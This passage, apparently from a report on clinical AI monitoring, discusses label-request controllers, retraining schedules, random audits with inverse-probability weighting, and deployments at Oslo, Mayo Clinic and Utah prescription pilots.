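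The controller in *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* shows how much accuracy a strict rate can cost. The data were not medical but images of everyday objects under changing light, clutter and other conditions. The network makes ten predictions with randomly drawn weights, and the uncertainty score is the share that differ from the most common answer. If the query rate so far exceeds the target by E, the controller sets the threshold at

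target + E^γ,

rounded to the nearest tenth. If the rate is below target by E, it subtracts E^γ instead. A smaller γ makes the controller stricter. With a target of 3%, the results were:

| γ | Labels requested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.00% | 73.9% |
| 0.10 | 3.00% | 86.8% |
| 0.50 | 3.96% | 90.8% |

The strictest setting kept to its budget but was 17 percentage points less accurate than the most lenient. The formula suggests that this is because the strictest setting in effect samples cases at regular intervals, regardless of their scores. With γ at 0.01, exceeding the budget by only 0.1 percentage points raises the threshold to 0.96, which rounds to 1, above any possible score, so the controller requests nothing. Falling below the budget by the same amount lowers the threshold to 0, so the controller requests the next case whatever its score.

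The controller came close to the best fixed threshold only with γ at 0.5, and at that setting it exceeded its 3% budget by a third. With a target of 0.5%, the same setting requested 3.34% of labels, nearly seven times the target. A hospital that adopted this controller for its accuracy would face more label requests than it had planned for.

### Budget debt

*WISE-ATTA* corrects overspending more gradually. It tracks the budget debt, which is the number of labels the target rate would have allowed so far minus the number used. It then works towards an adjusted rate:

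adjusted rate = target rate + debt / correction horizon.

Batches usually contain 64 cases, and the system gets one label from each batch it selects. Suppose the target is 5% of batches and the correction horizon is 100. At the target rate, the system would have requested ten labels after 200 batches. If it has requested six, the debt is four and the adjusted rate is 9%, so it selects batches that score in the top 9% of recent ones. If it has requested 14, the debt is minus four and only the top 1% qualify. When the system falls too far behind, it requests a label regardless of the batch's score.

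Because the threshold is a rank among recent batches, it doesn't depend on the scale of the score. If a scanner upgrade doubled every score, the system would select too many batches at first. The selection rate would then return to normal as new scores replaced the old ones in the system's record of the last 250 batches.

Unusually, the score counts the images in a batch that the model is confident about. The system is therefore more inclined to request labels when the model is confident about many of the images, on the theory that one correction is then more likely to help the model than to destabilise it. This might be reasonable for training, but patients most need an expert's input when the model is uncertain.

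The tests used distorted photographs, artistic renditions and sketches of ordinary objects, not medical data. With labels for half the batches in one continuous stream of distorted photographs, the error rate was 54.2%, compared with 54.9% when labels were requested at regular or random times. Having some labels mattered more than their timing. On the artistic renditions, labels for 20% of batches cut the error rate from 58.0% with no labels to 53.9%. Labels for 60% of batches worked almost as well as labels for all of them. CHILD's performance levelled off similarly at about 5% of cases.

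### Spending early or saving for drift

These policies tend to request labels early. *WISE-ATTA* requested more labels near the start of each stream, and on the sketches its requests then declined steadily. In the test on everyday objects, with a fixed threshold on disagreement, 46% of requests came in the first quarter of the period after each change and 13% in the last.

This pattern makes sense for learning, since the model is at its worst just after a change, but it concentrates the experts' work. A department that averages 20 requests a day would get about 37 a day during that first quarter. A strict controller would prevent the surge, but the model would then get fewer labels when they would improve it most.

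How much of the label budget to hold back depends on when the next change will come, which none of these policies can predict. Perkonigg and colleagues suggest adding to the budget as scans arrive instead of fixing it at the start. For example, a department with a budget of 5,200 labels a year could release 100 a week and let up to 100 unused ones carry over. It could then use up to 200 labels in the week of a scanner upgrade without using up the labels for a change six months later. With a single yearly budget, CASA could fail every autumn as it did on the Canon scans.

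The weekly release also protects clinicians by limiting requests to 200 a week. The hospital can check whether its radiologists have time for that many before it switches the system on.

### When the answers take effect

A label can't improve the model until an update uses it. *WISE-ATTA* updates its model after every batch and can use a label at once, but this makes it sensitive to late answers. In one test on sketches, the error rate was 58.0% when labels arrived immediately, 67.9% when they arrived 50 batches late, and 92.2% when they arrived 150 batches late. With no labels it was 66.8%, so labels 50 batches late were already slightly worse than none. Late labels probably do harm because they correct a version of the model that has since changed.

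Fifty batches is 3,200 images, or eight days of scans for a department that does 400 a day. An answer that takes half an hour would not cause that damage. The effect also depended heavily on the network. With a different one, a delay of 150 batches changed the result only from 64.6% to 65.8%.

Most clinical systems would collect labels and retrain at intervals. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared ways to choose when to retrain, using simulated data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults. The simulated streams had 10,000 cases, with a change halfway through and a limit of five, ten or 20 retrainings. The table gives accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

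| When the system retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detects a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best when the change was sudden or gradual, even though it did not use the data. The error threshold wasted its budget in the same way as CASA. When retraining was quick, random variation in the error rate triggered all of its retrainings before the change, so none were left afterwards. The statistical test often missed gradual change and left most of its budget unused. The error threshold did better than the fixed schedule on recurring change, but the difference was not statistically significant.

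The error threshold worked better when retraining was slower. When each retraining took 520 cases instead of 11, accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. The system couldn't start a new retraining while one was under way, so it still had some retrainings left when the change came. Requiring a minimum gap between retrainings would give the same protection without making each one slower.

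Slow retraining can also disrupt a schedule. When retraining was scheduled every 500 cases but took 520 cases to finish, every second retraining was skipped, so only ten of the 20 budgeted retrainings took place. A hospital that plans monthly updates but needs five weeks to train and validate each one will get an update every two months.

When the model also learned from each case as it arrived, none of 54 comparisons between scheduling policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. But Dasari used a simple linear model and gave it the correct answer to every case immediately. A hospital has answers for only a few cases, and a neural network updated one case at a time could forget earlier ones. Continuous updates would also go against Luo and colleagues' advice to keep new labels out of the running system.

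A burst of label requests after a change is much less useful when model releases are scheduled. If a department upgrades a scanner on 1 February and the next version of its model is due on 1 April, the old version will process about 23,600 scans in between, however many labels the radiologists supply. Requesting 37 labels a day in February instead of 20 would not deliver the improvement sooner. The department could spread its training requests evenly up to the April cutoff, or send them in quiet hours, and keep the busy hours for patients whose scans need a second reading.

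The hospital could still use early labels to detect that the model has become unsafe, then switch it off or bring the release forward. But detection is slow at a low query rate. Dasari's test applied its error threshold to the average over the latest 200 cases, which would take ten days to collect at 20 labels a day. If an uncertainty trigger selected those cases, they would also be harder than usual, and the model's error rate would look worse than it was.

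## Random audits of a model that chooses its own labels

An uncertainty trigger collects labels for the cases a model is least certain about, so the error rate on those cases is a poor estimate of the rate on the rest. Suppose 1,000 scans arrive and the model is uncertain about 100 of them. Radiologists review all 100 and find 30 errors. They also audit 50 scans drawn at random from the other 900 and find one error. The model was wrong on 31 of the 150 reviewed scans, or 20.7%. This overstates the error rate for all 1,000 scans, because uncertain scans make up two-thirds of the reviewed scans but only a tenth of the total.

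The correction is to weight each error by the inverse of that scan's chance of review:

estimated error rate = (sum of 1 / chance of review, over all errors found) / number of scans.

Every uncertain scan was sure to be reviewed, so each of the 30 errors found in that group counts once. Each confident scan had a 50 in 900, or 1 in 18, chance of being reviewed, so the one error found in that group counts as 18. The estimated error rate is (30 + 18) / 1,000, or 4.8%.

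Random audits work even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that confidence is used only to divide the cases into groups, and that random sampling within each group makes the estimate valid. A poor confidence score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Every case needs a chance of review

A fixed threshold gives confident scans no chance of review, and no weighting can correct for that. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* suggests detecting a decline in performance by requesting labels where uncertainty is highest. In the example, this would miss any decline among the confident scans. If their error rate rose from 2% to 6%, errors in the stream would rise from 48 to 84, but the error rate among the uncertain scans would still be 30%.

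The randomised rules of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and of Just and colleagues give every case some chance of a label request. If the system records that chance for each case, the requested labels can also serve as an audit. But very small chances make the audit's estimate unstable. A video frame with a 1 in 240 chance has a weight of 240, so a single error there could dominate the result. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) reduces this instability by dividing by the total weight of the reviewed cases instead of the number of cases, but this adds a small bias.

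Medical statisticians call the same problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. It can also make a test look better than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 scans, 80 of which show bleeding, and clears 900, 20 of which show bleeding. It finds 80 of the 100 bleeds, or 80%. If radiologists check only the flagged scans, they never see the 20 it missed, and the model appears to find every bleed.

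Researchers in India used inverse-probability weighting to correct for missing biopsy results in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of cervical cancer screening. Of 2,331 women, only 670 had biopsy results. Women who tested negative had a full examination only if a random draw selected them, and some women refused. For each combination of results on three screening tests, the researchers weighted the women with biopsies to represent first the 781 who came for examination and then the whole group. They had to assume that women who refused were like those with the same test results who accepted. A hospital would have to make a similar assumption about audit requests that nobody answered on a busy shift.

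### An interval that rests on one error

The 4.8% estimate depends heavily on the single error found in the audit. It would have been 3.0% with no errors and 6.6% with two. An exact 95% interval for the number of errors among the 900 confident scans runs from 1 to 93, which corresponds to an error rate of 3.1% to 12.3% for the whole stream.

The table shows what a larger audit would cost at three minutes per scan, if 2% of the audited scans were still wrong.

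| Confident scans audited | Errors found | Radiologist time | 95% interval for the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 hours | 3.1% to 12.3% |
| 200 | 4 | 10 hours | 3.7% to 7.2% |
| 450 | 9 | 22.5 hours | 4.1% to 5.9% |
| 900 | 18 | 45 hours | exactly 4.8% |

The usual approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 1.3% to 8.3% for the smallest audit. The lower end is impossible because radiologists have already found 31 errors in the 1,000 scans, so the error rate is at least 3.1%. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) warns of the same problem in small samples, where an unbiased audit estimate can still have intervals that miss the true value too often.

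Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, showed how unstable corrections for verification bias can be. When they varied the number of missed cases in one simulated dataset from zero to four, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 (a nearly useless test) to 0.852 (a good one).

A model can still make errors when an audit finds none. A common rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/n, where n is the number of cases reviewed, so the error rate could be as high as 6% after 50 clean reviews. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses this limit instead of zero to decide where to send the next round of reviews. Otherwise, the groups whose error rate is least known would get no further reviews.

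More efficient sampling can reduce the number of expert labels an audit needs. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the cases into groups, favours the more doubtful cases within each group, and uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, plain random sampling had 1.65 times the mean squared error of this method. Favouring doubtful cases without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling on that dataset. On handwritten digits, where only 1% of answers were wrong, the method's advantage with 100 labels was about ninefold.

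### Accepting labels without review

An audit can also control how much work the system takes over from experts. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) introduces such a system, CARED, for pathologists who label cell types on a tissue slide. Cells arrive in batches of about 500, and the mix of types changes as the pathologist moves across the slide.

For each cell, CARED builds a prediction set, a list of every type whose score passes the cutoff for that type. If the set contains one type, CARED accepts that label without review, and if it is empty, CARED accepts the highest-scoring type. If it contains several types, the pathologist chooses among them later. After building the sets, CARED also selects a random tenth of the batch for expert review, including cells whose labels it would otherwise have accepted.

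The cutoffs depend on how often the lists miss the true type. With a target of 10%, each type's cutoff starts at the score that 10% of recently reviewed cells of that type fall below. After each batch, CARED updates that percentage:

new level = old level + step × (target × cells reviewed − misses).

Suppose experts review 20 cells of one type and find that five of the lists omit that type. With a step of 0.01, the level changes by 0.01 × (2 − 5), from 10% to 7%. The cutoff drops, the lists grow longer and CARED accepts fewer cells. Because the audit is random, the miss rate among the reviewed cells estimates the rate among the rest, even when the stream changes.

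Zhang and colleagues tested this on 315,404 cells from three slides, one each of pancreas, lung and ovary. They used labels derived from gene activity in place of an expert's answers. The total share of wrong automatic labels stayed below the 10% target. In lung tissue, up to 70% of cells needed no review. In the pancreas, CARED accepted almost no automatic labels for hormone-producing endocrine cells, because the model was unreliable on them. These cells make up 2% of that slide, so a typical batch supplies only one reviewed example for adjusting their cutoff.

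They also replayed a real annotation stream, in which one trained researcher labelled 1,374 colon cells over 37 rounds. Only about four labels per round were available for the audit, but the error stayed close to the target. This test is closer to real work because the annotator chose the order of the cells. But it was still a replay, and it combined the rarer cell types into one group.

The 10% target allows more than 10% of the accepted labels to be wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 cells, experts audit 100, CARED accepts 700 and a pathologist labels the other 200 later. The guarantee allows errors on 10% of the 900 unaudited cells. All 90 errors could be among the 700 accepted labels, making 13% of them wrong. If CARED accepted only 200 cells, 45% of them could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they control errors over the stream, not among the accepted cells.

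The guarantee also holds only in the long run. It allows a bad week as long as later weeks make up for it, which is acceptable for a research dataset but not for the patients seen that week. CARED worked with as few as 1% of cells reviewed, but it approached the target more slowly. The part of the gap due to audit sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of cells, and is about 3.3 times as large with 1% reviewed as with 10%. A department that does 400 scans a day would need more than a year to produce as many scans as there were cells in the ovary slide alone (150,748).

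### Acting on an upper limit for the error rate

CARED passes more work to experts when the model does badly, but it doesn't repair the model. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use random audits to decide what to do next. Their controller samples labels from a recent window of 1,024 cases and calculates an upper limit on the model's error rate. In simplified form, the limit is

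observed error rate + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, set at 5%. Separate monitors, most of which need no labels, estimate what kind of drift is under way. These monitors can affect how many labels the controller requests, but the cases themselves have to be a random sample.

When the limit is at or below 20%, the controller chooses among four low-cost actions: do nothing, recalibrate the probabilities, adapt the model to recent unlabelled cases or request more labels. Above 20%, it hands cases to humans and schedules either a return to an earlier version of the model or a full retraining. In the paper's cost units, a label costs 0.05, a handoff 0.3, a return to an earlier version 1.5 and retraining 12.

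Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and presented the images one hospital at a time. Labels arrived 50 steps after each request. A step counted as unsafe if the error rate on the cases the model handled was above 20%.

| Response to drift | Cost | Unsafe steps | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
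| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the limit | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

They then varied the delay and the label budget separately.

| Setting | Cost | Unsafe steps | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 50-step delay, 3,000 labels | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |
| No delay | 23.1 | 0 | 54 |
| 100-step delay | 26.2 | 1 | 78 |
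| 1,000 labels | 21.4 | 2 | 86 |
| 5,000 labels | 26.8 | 0 | 55 |

A smaller budget slowed recovery more than a longer delay did. But the delay did not depend on how many labels the controller requested, whereas a real queue would slow down as requests increased.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. With 64 labels and no errors, the limit is still 30%, and getting it below 20% takes about 170 error-free labels. The controller requests at most 64 labels at a time, so it would have to combine several rounds and hand over cases in the meantime. Yet a total cost of 24.6 allows at most 82 handoff steps. The tests may have used a less strict limit or counted costs differently, so they are weak evidence for how many labels a hospital would need.

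Handing cases over also creates work. If the CT model handed all 400 scans to radiologists, they would need 20 hours a day at three minutes per scan. Lamaakal and colleagues note that handoffs can increase human workload, but do not report how many cases the controller handed over.

### Estimating accuracy between audits

A system could use fewer expert labels by estimating its own accuracy and requesting labels only when that estimate becomes uncertain. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) does this for gradual changes. Its method, IUPM, matches each new case to similar cases in the previous batch, matches those to the batch before, and so on back to the original labelled data.

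Suppose 80% of the matching weight for a new scan traces back to bleeds and 20% to normal scans. If the model reports a bleed, IUPM estimates an 80% chance that the report is right. The uncertainty for that scan is the standard deviation, √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. When the average uncertainty over a batch exceeds 0.1, IUPM requests labels for the most uncertain scans and uses them in later matching.

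On an artificial dataset that rotated over 100 steps, the estimated accuracy of a neural network was off by an average of 10 percentage points without new labels and about 2 with them. IUPM requested labels on 10 occasions, while choosing cases at random took 23 to give an equally accurate estimate. On school yearbook portraits from 1936 to 2013, IUPM was the only method tested that detected a fall in accuracy between 1966 and 1996. Koebler and colleagues did not test IUPM on medical data.

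IUPM can't replace random audits. It assumes that similar cases in successive batches have similar labels, and the proven limit on its error grows with every batch. If radiologists began to report tiny bleeds, the new scans would resemble old ones labelled normal, and IUPM could be confidently wrong. Because it requests labels only for uncertain cases, it might never request the ones that would reveal the error. Its requests also come in bursts. In the artificial tests, each request covered half a batch. If a batch were a day's 400 scans, labelling half of them would take a radiologist ten hours.

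### Splitting the budget

Auditing confident cases is an inefficient way to find errors. In the opening example, it takes two and a half hours of radiologist time per error found, compared with ten minutes for reviewing uncertain scans. Most audit labels only confirm what the model already predicted, so the model usually learns less from them. They can still be useful for training, since random selection did as well as uncertainty scores in several of the imaging tests. Training also doesn't always need the weights. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that the bias from choosing informative cases can help a model generalise.

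If the only aim were to measure the error rate, most reviews should go to the confident scans. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, assign reviews to each group roughly in proportion to

number of cases × √( error rate × (1 − error rate) ).

For the uncertain scans this is 100 × 0.46, or 46, and for the confident ones it is 900 × 0.14, or 126. Of 150 reviews, about 40 should therefore go to uncertain scans and 110 to confident ones. This would cut the standard error from 1.7 to about 1.3 percentage points. But it would leave 60 uncertain scans unreviewed, and the model would be wrong on about 18 of them, which is unacceptable when those patients still need a decision.

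Lin and colleagues mix this allocation with ordinary random sampling so that no group is neglected. They also use intervals that remain valid even if the auditor checks them after every review, so an audit can stop as soon as it is precise enough. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, their method typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. An existing method whose intervals also stay valid after every review typically needed 4,021.

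A reasonable split gives deferrals priority but reserves a few requests for random audits, which neither deferrals nor training can use. With 20 requests a day, a department might reserve five to audit confident scans, which would take 15 minutes a day and produce 100 audits in 20 days. Suppose it investigates whenever at least five of the 100 are wrong. If the true error rate among confident scans is 2%, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If the rate has risen to 6%, the chance of detecting it is 72%. Ten audits a day would give the same result in ten days but would leave five fewer requests a day for deferrals and training.

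The department could temporarily increase the audits after a scanner upgrade or a new model release. A random sample can also show whether a burst of training labels would be worthwhile. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) reports experiments on artificial data in which each retraining used 2,000 labels. Retraining raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points when only the inputs had changed, but from 60% to 86% when the rule linking inputs to labels had changed. When labels arrived late, detection of a change in that rule was late by exactly the same amount of time.

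Auditing rare errors requires very accurate answers from the radiologist. If the model and the radiologist are each wrong on 2% of confident scans, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 4%, so the model will appear to make twice as many errors as it does. A second reader could settle these disagreements. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that auditors work without seeing the model's answer and also review a random sample of agreements. Otherwise, a radiologist who accepts the model's answer would make the model look more accurate than it is.

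## Hospital systems that learn from clinicians' labels

Published accounts from Oslo, Mayo Clinic and Utah describe clinicians who correct or check AI output during ordinary care, but none of these systems is known to request a label because its model is uncertain. Instead, staff correct the errors they notice, or physicians review cases on a fixed schedule. A German study of surgical video chose cases by the model's uncertainty, but people labelled them after the operations.

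### Radiologists who mark errors in Oslo

The VIOLA-AI model outlines bleeding on head CT scans. Researchers at Oslo University Hospital ran it on NeoMedSys, a platform they built to take scans from the hospital's image archive, show radiologists the model's output and store their corrections for retraining. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use from June to August 2024. In that time, 2,167 patients with a suspected head injury or stroke had scans on six CT scanners, and 154 had a bleed.

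A radiographer or radiologist had to send each scan to the platform by hand. On average, the model took three minutes to return an outline of the bleed, or a green circle if it found none, while the radiologist's own report took 35 minutes. Radiologists who noticed a false alarm, a missed bleed or a poor outline could mark the error and redraw the outline. Clinicians therefore initiated every label, and the model's uncertainty was not used to request any.

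Unlike an uncertainty trigger, this arrangement can catch errors that the model made with confidence, because radiologists read every scan anyway. But it depends on people remembering to take an extra step, and many scans reached the platform late because staff had not sent them at the time. Liu and colleagues kept the study to three months partly to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who sent the scans. They do not report how long a correction took.

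The corrections produced 40 new training cases, about one for every 54 patients, and all 40 showed bleeding. Version 1 of the model had learned mainly from 100 public scans. Version 2 added 152 more public scans and 206 from local hospitals, which the team had collected outside the platform. Version 3 added the 40 corrected cases. The team tested each version on the 154 bleeds from the study period and on 70 bleeds held out from training. Both tests used the same 150 scans without bleeding.

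| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study period** | | | |
| Bleeds found | 79.2% | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Bleed-free scans cleared | 80.7% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| AUC | 0.873 | 0.913 | 0.949 |
| **Held-out cases** | | | |
| Bleeds found | 84.2% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Bleed-free scans cleared | 84.7% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| AUC | 0.903 | 0.984 | 0.994 |

The share of bleeds found rose by 11 percentage points from version 1 to version 3. Liu and colleagues credit radiologists' feedback with the whole improvement, but it accounts for at most 7 of those points because only the last update used corrections from the platform.

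Even that may be too generous, because radiologists made the 40 corrections during the same period that the 154 test bleeds came from, and the paper doesn't report whether the team removed the corrected cases from the test. Version 3 found 139 of the 154 bleeds and version 2 found 128. If the corrected cases stayed in, all 11 extra bleeds could be ones that version 3 had trained on. The held-out cases avoid this problem, but version 2 had already found 69 of those 70 bleeds, which left almost no room to improve. Version 3 found the last one and raised six more false alarms.

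The false alarms are also puzzling, because both tests used the same 150 bleed-free scans, yet version 2 cleared 94.0% of them in one test and 88.7% in the other. A different cutoff in each test might explain the gap. The scans were also unusually hard, because the team had picked ones that earlier versions wrongly flagged. That makes all three versions look worse than they would on ordinary scans, and it probably exaggerates the progress since version 1.

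An uncertainty trigger might have found some of the missed bleeds. In the examples Liu and colleagues show, the model gave the bleeding a probability of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, below its cutoff of 0.5. A trigger that fired between 0.4 and 0.6, like the one in the earlier example of a patient who fell at home, would have missed nearly all of them. A trigger that fired from 0.2 upwards would have caught them, but it would also have requested labels for any bleed-free scans in that range, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many there were. The Oslo team could find out by replaying the three months of scans and counting the requests.

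### Surgical video labelled after the operation

In *Active learning for extracting surgomic features in robot-assisted minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Brandenburg, Jenke and colleagues (2023) compared uncertainty sampling with regular sampling, adding operations one at a time as a working hospital would. They used 26 videos of robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus from Heidelberg and Dresden, 22 for training and four for testing. Half of the videos came from new operations and half from an existing collection, and the researchers kept them in chronological order.

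The networks had to recognise six instruments, two anatomical structures, and the amounts of blood and smoke. In each of ten cycles, the researchers added a new video. Regular sampling took one frame every two minutes from that video. The uncertainty method took the same number of frames from all the videos so far, choosing those on which predictions differed most between dropout runs. It therefore chose from a growing pool, whereas the policies in the replayed surgical video study chose from a stream. The team retrained both sets of networks after every cycle.

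Five medical students and a surgical resident labelled 14,004 frames. At least three of them labelled each frame independently, and the majority label was used. This required more than 42,000 readings. Brandenburg and colleagues measured the labelling effort in frames, not hours.

After ten cycles, the average F1 score was 0.69 with uncertainty and 0.57 with regular sampling. The separate results are less convincing.

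| | Uncertainty | Regular sampling | Test frames showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautery hook | 0.94 | 0.92 | 196 |
| Vessel sealer | 0.90 | 0.77 | 161 |
| Suction | 0.67 | 0.68 | 43 |
| Scissors | 0.35 | 0.40 | 12 |
| Metal clip applier | 0.92 | 0.36 | 6 |
| Large clip applier | 0.73 | 0.00 | 5 |
| Azygos vein | 0.69 | 0.71 | 207 |
| Gastric tube | 0.73 | 0.74 | 144 |
| Blood, all levels | 0.42 | 0.43 | 604 |
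| Smoke, all levels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 604 |

The entire advantage comes from the two clip appliers, which together appear in only 11 of the 604 test frames. Without them, the averages are 0.65 for uncertainty and 0.67 for regular sampling. The gain on the vessel sealer is better supported, with 161 test frames and a statistically significant difference in the last cycle. Selecting by uncertainty found many more frames with the four rarer instruments (1,512 against 607), which fits the result for the curved scissors in the replayed study. But it missed frames with heavy smoke or bleeding, because the networks had initially been trained on too few of them for their uncertainty to pick them out.

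Uncertainty sampling also drew most of its labels from one hospital. Heidelberg and Dresden each supplied 11 training videos, but the frames selected for the instrument network included 2,530 from Heidelberg and 734 from Dresden. The suction device is silver in Heidelberg and black in Dresden, and the selected frames showed the silver one 1,028 times and the black one 37 times. The network was no better at recognising suction than the network with regular sampling, which had fewer than half as many examples. Hospitals that share a label budget could set a minimum number of labels for each site to prevent this imbalance.

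The study also gives some direct evidence that uncertain cases are harder to label. On the anatomical structures, all three annotators agreed on 90% of the regularly sampled frames but on only 84% of those chosen by uncertainty. The annotators had complained about the difficulty before anyone analysed the results. Instruments, blood and smoke showed no such difference. But for blood and smoke, individual annotators agreed poorly however the frames had been chosen, and Brandenburg and colleagues concluded that each frame needs three to five people. One question about smoke could therefore take as much expert time as several about scissors.

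The team tested the finished networks live in an operating room in Heidelberg. They hid the output from the surgeon to avoid influencing the operation, and they did not ask for labels.

### Corrections that staff already make

At Mayo Clinic in the United States, some labels come from work that staff would do anyway. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, and most of them outline organs or process images. Imaging specialists check and correct the outlines from four algorithms before anyone uses them for surgical planning or patient education. For three algorithms, the clinic keeps the corrected outlines to study errors and train future models.

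One of the 17 draws outlines of the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain. When it works, the median turnaround for a finished outline is 19 minutes, compared with 44 minutes when it fails and specialists draw the outline from scratch. These times include any waiting, so they overstate the work involved, but outlines are clearly too slow to request in large numbers. A department can still save the corrections that specialists have to make anyway, because saving them takes no extra expert time.

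Radiologists review results from four other algorithms in a viewer called ROCKET, where they can accept a result, reject it or send it to a specialist for rework. These clicks are less reliable as labels than corrected outlines. Radiologists can read and use a result without clicking anything. In one week, clicks on a body composition algorithm jumped because a new user who wanted the kidney stone algorithm's results had been clicking on the wrong ones. If the system had trained on every accepted result as a correct answer, it would have stored those clicks as labels. Cook and colleagues found the mistake because they chart weekly clicks, and they changed their training materials.

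The same charts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, somebody had renamed a type of MRI series, and the routing software no longer recognised it. A model that receives no scans sends no label requests, so a hospital that counts only requests could mistake a broken connection for a confident model. The hospital should therefore count incoming scans too.

New scanners caused a different failure. The artery algorithm failed more and more often through much of 2024, but specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. The annual review examined them together and traced them to large images and thin slices, mostly from a new type of CT scanner. The algorithm ran for over an hour on some of these scans before failing, longer than a specialist needed to draw the outline by hand. An uncertainty trigger would not have helped, because a model that crashes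 produces no score. Mayo stopped sending such scans to the algorithm and began work on a new model.

Cook and colleagues give no retraining schedule. User reports and yearly reviews lead to requests for improvements, which the team ranks. They measured use, failures and changes in the incoming data, but not whether saved corrections made a later model more accurate.

An earlier project at Mayo Clinic's Florida campus shows why a person sometimes has to initiate labelling. White, Demirer and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists*, tested a model that identifies small implanted devices on chest X-rays, so that staff know whether an MRI is safe. The model could recognise nine types. During a simulated trial, three new types of heart recorder appeared, all approved in 2020, and the model could not identify them, however uncertain it was. The team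 retrained it to recognise all 12 types. The old version had identified 94.5% of devices correctly in the first trial, and the new version identified 95% in a second.

### Reviews that become rarer

Utah is testing a schedule in which the review rate falls as experience grows. Nolla Health's system prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin, and chooses only from treatment pathways approved in advance. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

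| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | After the prescription, daily |
| 3 | Until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027 | A sample, weekly |

The patient's place in the sequence triggers the label request, regardless of the model's confidence. A physician who disagrees in stage 1 can stop the prescription, but in stage 2 the patient may have started the treatment by the time the physician reads the case. That delay is tolerable for an acne cream but would not be for a missed bleed.

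The first stage is short for a test of safety. Nolla states that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. If they disagree with four of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% interval for the true rate of disagreement runs from about 1% to 10%. If they find no harmful prescriptions among those 100, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule for audits that find no errors.

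In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion handles prescription renewals, and physician review is reduced only after the system meets set agreement rates. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before a prescription goes out, and their agreement with the system must exceed 98%. They then review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and agreement must exceed 99% before the pilot moves to monthly random samples. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, so a system with a true agreement rate of 96% would have about a 3% chance of meeting it.

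Nolla is not known to retrain its model on the reviews in its pilot. ASCO AI in Oncology describes them only as oversight. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla, the company must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must sign a written approval of any amendment to that proposal. If Nolla did retrain its model on physicians' decisions, it would be sensible to return to stage 1 for a time, because the earlier reviews would not cover the new version.

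The position on training is clearer for a third pilot, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, which renews existing prescriptions. The company states that it never uses patients' information to train AI models. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The slides also list changes to the pilot, including removing one drug and clarifying the process for others. A hospital can likewise act on reviews by narrowing what a system may do, without changing the model's weights.

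Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She also questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### The rules between a label and a new model

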